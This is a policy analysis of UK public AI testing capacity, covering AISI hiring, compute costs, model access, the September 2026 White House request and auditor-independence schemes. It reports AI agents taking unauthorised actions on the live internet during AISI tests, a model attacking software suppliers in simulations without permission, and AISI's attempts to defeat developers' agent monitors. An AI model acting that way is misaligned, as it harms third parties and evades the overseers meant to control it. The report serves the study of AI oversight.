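Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

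This is better evidence than the studies of medical trials, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. But they introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the repeat measurements and the bonus.

A similar scheme could work for X-ray models. Every vendor would pay into a pool, and a regulator would assign each model to one of several approved assurance firms. The regulator would then repeat perhaps one test in ten on scans that neither the vendor nor the firm had seen. The vendors would still pay for the testing, but they couldn't choose a lenient tester or threaten to drop a strict one.

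This would be harder to do for frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of industrial plants and plenty of auditors, while only a few organisations can test the most capable models, and some already work closely with the developers. A second auditor can also check the first by measuring a chimney's smoke again, but two competent testers may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous. Planted faults would help, because the regulator would know in advance what the testers should find.

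## Do these schemes help public bodies keep pace with private AI research?

Partnerships give public testing bodies useful software, joint research and access to models, but they have not supplied most of the staff. AISI, the UK's main public tester of advanced AI, built its team largely by hiring people directly. Even a skilled team may not get the newest models to test. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them, and AISI had no legal power to demand access.

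To keep pace, a public body needs skilled staff, computing power, access to models and enough speed to finish tests before the results are out of date. How much it needs depends on what it tests. A regulator that checks X-ray models might manage with five experts, a good collection of scans and a few rented processors. AISI tests the most capable general-purpose models, so it has to compete for staff with the companies that build them.

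### AISI hired most of its own testers

When the chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI) arrived in government in June 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher, who advised the Secretary of State. Less than a year later, AISI counted more than 30 technical researchers. According to its website, it now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

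Some of this growth was very fast. The AI Security Institute announced in a February 2024 progress report, listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*, that 23 new researchers had started since October.

Government departments normally have to recruit by open competition, but the Civil Service Commission can allow exceptions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government, and cite the Commission's January 2026 account of urgent and specialist recruitment. They add that AISI did this while paying less than the private sector, but don't say how much less. AISI tells applicants they will have priority access to top models, plenty of computing power and a team that can "operate like a startup". If access to models helps attract applicants, losing it could also make it harder for AISI to recruit.

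Partnerships mattered more at the beginning. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then known, had two dozen researchers and had partnered with 22 organisations to help it run evaluations. Its technical staff has since roughly quadrupled. AISI's headline total doesn't separate permanent employees from people on loan, but it mostly describes its growth in terms of recruitment. An agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024 provided for transfers of expert staff. In later posts, AISI announced several joint tests with the Americans but no staff transfers.

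Direct hiring has its own weakness because important people leave. Jade Leung, who helped to set up AISI, stepped down as its full-time chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains an adviser as vice-chair. AISI also changed its director between December 2025 and September 2026. Neither change is evidence that companies are hiring people away with higher pay, but a team that relies on a few well-known experts is affected when one steps back.

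### A KTP's yearly budget would last an OpenAI researcher 57 days

AISI advertises "substantial funding and computing resources" but doesn't give amounts. Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but that comparison leaves out private companies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $552,000 over 230 working days, or about £410,000 at $1.35 to the pound. A typical KTP costs about £102,000 a year, including the associate's salary, and that whole sum would pay for 57 days of AI use at the OpenAI researcher's rate.

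The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI doesn't have to pay its own list prices and its researchers use AI for many things besides testing. But a public body does have to buy its AI. If each of AISI's 100 technical staff used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher, the bill at list prices would be about $55 million a year.

Testers need a lot of computing power because a model may succeed only after many attempts, or after working on a problem for a long time. Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a practice network each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

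1 − 0.98^*n*

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 87% |

A tester who can afford only ten attempts will probably see them all fail and may conclude that the agent isn't dangerous, even though a criminal who can afford a hundred will probably get in. AISI has found this sort of problem in practice, and showed that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes which tasks it can solve and even how fast AI seems to be improving. It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

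Better statistics can cut some of the cost of testing. A tester needs few repeats to estimate the success rate of an agent that solves a task every time, but many for one that solves it about half the time. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and spends the remaining budget where results are still uncertain. A KTP or a doctoral student could do useful work of this kind, since it depends more on good ideas than on a large computer.

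### Sharing the software

AISI's most widely shared contribution is probably Inspect, the testing software it made freely available in 2024. A small assurance firm that wants to test a hospital's chatbot, for example, can write a set of patients' questions and a rule for marking the answers. Inspect can then put the questions to the chatbot, carry on a conversation over several turns, let the chatbot use tools such as a search engine, and have another AI model mark the answers. Without Inspect, the firm would have to build and maintain software to do all of this itself.

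AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, software that confines agents to a closed environment, and a tool for searching records of what the agents did. In June 2026 it published more of the system behind its evaluations as an Engineering Playbook. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect.

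Inspect supports the view that working together spreads common tools, but AISI's own staff developed it, so it also supports direct hiring. The government paid a team of engineers once, and any regulator, university or assurance firm can now use the result, including public bodies that can't host a KTP associate.

Inspect saves skilled testers a lot of time. But testers still have to decide which questions are worth asking and which answers are dangerous, so the software may also help an unskilled tester produce a poor test more quickly.

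The AI Security Institute (AISI) also shares methods with other governments. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice guide from a ten-member network that includes Japan, Kenya and the European Union. A guide like this could help a small country avoid, at little expense, mistakes that larger institutes have already made.

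### What access does AISI get?

The AI Security Institute says it had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models by December 2025. It has research agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the AI voice company ElevenLabs, and works voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some of this access goes well beyond what an ordinary customer gets. AISI can switch off the filters that developers use to block cyber attacks, which helps it find out what a model can do. It has tested an early version of a Claude model before release, and has tried to defeat the systems that leading companies use to monitor their own AI agents. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, so AISI's relationships with developers are valuable. These partnerships have given it access that it couldn't have gained by hiring staff.

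However, AISI can't compel a company to share anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation.

### What happened in September 2026

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers. It cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

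The official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners, "because they're American companies". AISI couldn't have changed this priority by training better testers.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to a Reuters summary of the report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

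Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and AISI probably went without some models for longer. Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month on which Anthropic had not submitted a model. The end date is also uncertain, because the reversal allowed companies to share their models but doesn't show when AISI received any.

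The reversal may have come too late for some models. On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If AISI hadn't seen them by then, it could no longer find serious faults before customers started using them.

During the dispute, on 28 September, AISI published an evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, which attacked software suppliers in simulations without permission. AISI could also test open models, which anyone can download and run because their developers release the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

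If companies or the White House shut AISI out again, it could therefore still use open models to estimate what the best closed models could do half a year earlier. That could be enough for a report on long-term trends, but it would be little help to a bank that needs to know this month what a new model can do to its defences.

### CAISI's advantage is political

AISI's US counterpart is CAISI, a part of the Commerce Department formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026, the AI Security Institute was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The new name fits President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI" ("Super Intelligence"). *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026)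 reports that, during a nationwide grounding of flights, the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter on the term.

CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A spokesperson told Axios that earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing in updated form. Cybersecurity Dive called the new testing arrangement a significant reversal for an administration that had scrapped AI security reviews as too burdensome. The White House had begun to change its mind after Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly.

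A voluntary agreement means more when the government behind it can put pressure on the company. The September request was not binding, but Anthropic appears to have gone along with it. Earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg, the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A developer based in San Francisco has more reason to cooperate with the US government than with the UK government.

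Outsiders can't easily judge how good CAISI's tests are. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI's standards were unclear when the agreements began. The White House settled a voluntary framework for testing in August 2026 but hadn't released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. AISI publishes far more of its software and methods than CAISI does, so other testers can learn more from it, although it has a weaker claim to see American models first.

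The two bodies still work together. In July they jointly tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. Sharing the work saves both effort, and neither needs an American developer's permission to do it.

### Seven weeks against two years

Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. At that rate, it would release about 60 during a two-year KTP. Google probably won't sustain that rate, and related models can share many of the same tests, but AISI took about two years to test its first 30 or so models from all developers.

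| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A KTP, including the application and recruitment | Can be more than three years |
| The KTP project itself | 12–36 months |
| Finding a KTP associate | Up to nine months |
| AISI taking on 23 researchers in 2023–24 | Up to about four months |
| AISI resuming most evaluations after its 2026 incident | About nine weeks |
| Google releasing four models | Seven weeks |

AI agents are also taking on longer tasks. AISI reported in 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete unaided was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. If the length doubled every four months, it would double six times during a two-year KTP, and agents could then do tasks 64 times as long. A test that seemed very hard when the university wrote its application might be trivial by the time the associate wrote the final report.

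A slow scheme can still be worthwhile if it teaches something that changes slowly. Hospitals don't replace their scanners every few months, so two years spent learning how portable scanners cause errors could be useful for a decade. Learning the statistics of small samples could be useful for just as long. A two-year project on the weaknesses of one chatbot would be a much worse use of a KTP, because its developer might well replace the chatbot before the project finished.

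Secondments can be quicker to arrange, though the first US Tech Force recruits took months to start work. The best option for fast-moving work is probably a permanent team that can adapt its tests to each new model and has money to bring in specialists for a few weeks when something unfamiliar turns up.

### Why AISI had to pause

In late July 2026, AI agents that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, and their investigation found no evidence of real-world harm. In its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, AISI acknowledged that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier generations of models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the agents became more capable.

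AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had to make three changes before resuming them:

- tighter controls on agents' internet access
- monitoring that watches each test as it runs
- a fresh look at how it designs its tests and the environments they run in

Several teams worked on this with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October they had finished the first phase, and AISI could resume most of its evaluations. Staff also had to read the test records, check older ones for similar behaviour and arrange an outside review by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

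A fifteen-person assurance firm couldn't spare several teams for two months. Even AISI lost time, because it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when the incident happened, and both companies had newer models by the end of September. For a few days that month, AISI had to deal with the White House's request while its riskiest tests were still paused.

The incident also changes which secondments would be useful. AISI needed network engineers, people who could monitor an agent in real time and managers willing to stop a test, whereas governments tend to think the shortage is of people who can write clever tests. For some of the roles AISI needed to fill, a bank or a cloud computing company might have better candidates than an AI developer, and would bring fewer conflicts of interest because AISI doesn't test those companies' models.

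### Should AISI build up the assurance market?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should do more to support British assurance firms. AISI would keep developing Inspect until it became the industry's standard tool, which would make it cheaper to start a firm. AISI would also help set requirements for assurance in sensitive areas such as power stations, where the government may want a domestic supplier. UKAS could then certify the firms that met them, giving public bodies a list of firms they could trust.

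Certification is a good idea because customers currently struggle to tell good assurance from bad. The government would also create demand for assurance, which a training scheme can't do. A hospital that needed an X-ray model tested could hire a certified firm without first becoming an expert in assurance.

Their case for putting AISI in charge is weaker. They argue that no other public body is better placed, but the National Physical Laboratory already has a £10.5 million contract for a centre that develops test methods and helps companies, and BCS's consortium is working on skills. They also overstate the economic benefits. They say the market could be worth nearly £20 billion by 2030, but the government's roadmap gives 2035. They associate 12,500 jobs with the firms and think tanks around AISI, but that figure is DSIT's count of everyone working for assurance suppliers, a group that includes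 hundreds of AI developers and diversified firms.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise that AISI would need a wider mandate and warn against overstretching its technical staff. They suggest, for example, that it avoid becoming a research funder, although it already runs the £27 million Alignment Project. The two months AISI spent on its own security show how little spare time those staff have. AISI could reasonably maintain Inspect and advise on certification, and leave helping individual firms to somebody else.

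### Would legal powers help more than partnerships?

One argument for spending less on partnerships is that the existing schemes mainly help companies. Few KTP associates can have gone to public bodies, and most graduates of Denmark's company-based doctorates work in the private sector. On this view, the government should hire its own testers and pass a law giving them access to models.

AISI could hire experienced people in a few months only because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford had already spent years training them. A government that hires testers without helping to train any is competing for a small number of people, and it takes each one from a university or an assurance firm. Doctoral centres like the one at York could increase the number of trained people, even if most of their graduates never work for the state.

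A legal right to test models would have been more useful in September than another training scheme, but it might not have solved the problem. If the UK required developers to let AISI test their models before selling them in Britain, and the White House told a company not to share a model, the company could obey both governments by delaying its UK launch. AISI would eventually test the model, but British customers would have to wait, and ministers might come under pressure to grant exemptions.

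A law about releases could also come too late. AISI said in October that risks were now emerging while companies were still developing a model, so testers may need to see systems that no one outside the company has used. A company might be more willing to show an unfinished model to a partner than to an enforcer. AISI says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers and wants to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later inform formal standards. But a developer can stop cooperating whenever it likes.

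The balance is different for a regulator that assesses X-ray models. Vendors that want to sell to British hospitals have a strong reason to cooperate with the regulator, and foreign governments are unlikely to object. The regulator could make good use of a university expert on portable scanners for two years, and she wouldn't need a frontier developer's computing budget. But it couldn't host her through a KTP, so it would have to arrange a secondment or fund a permanent post.
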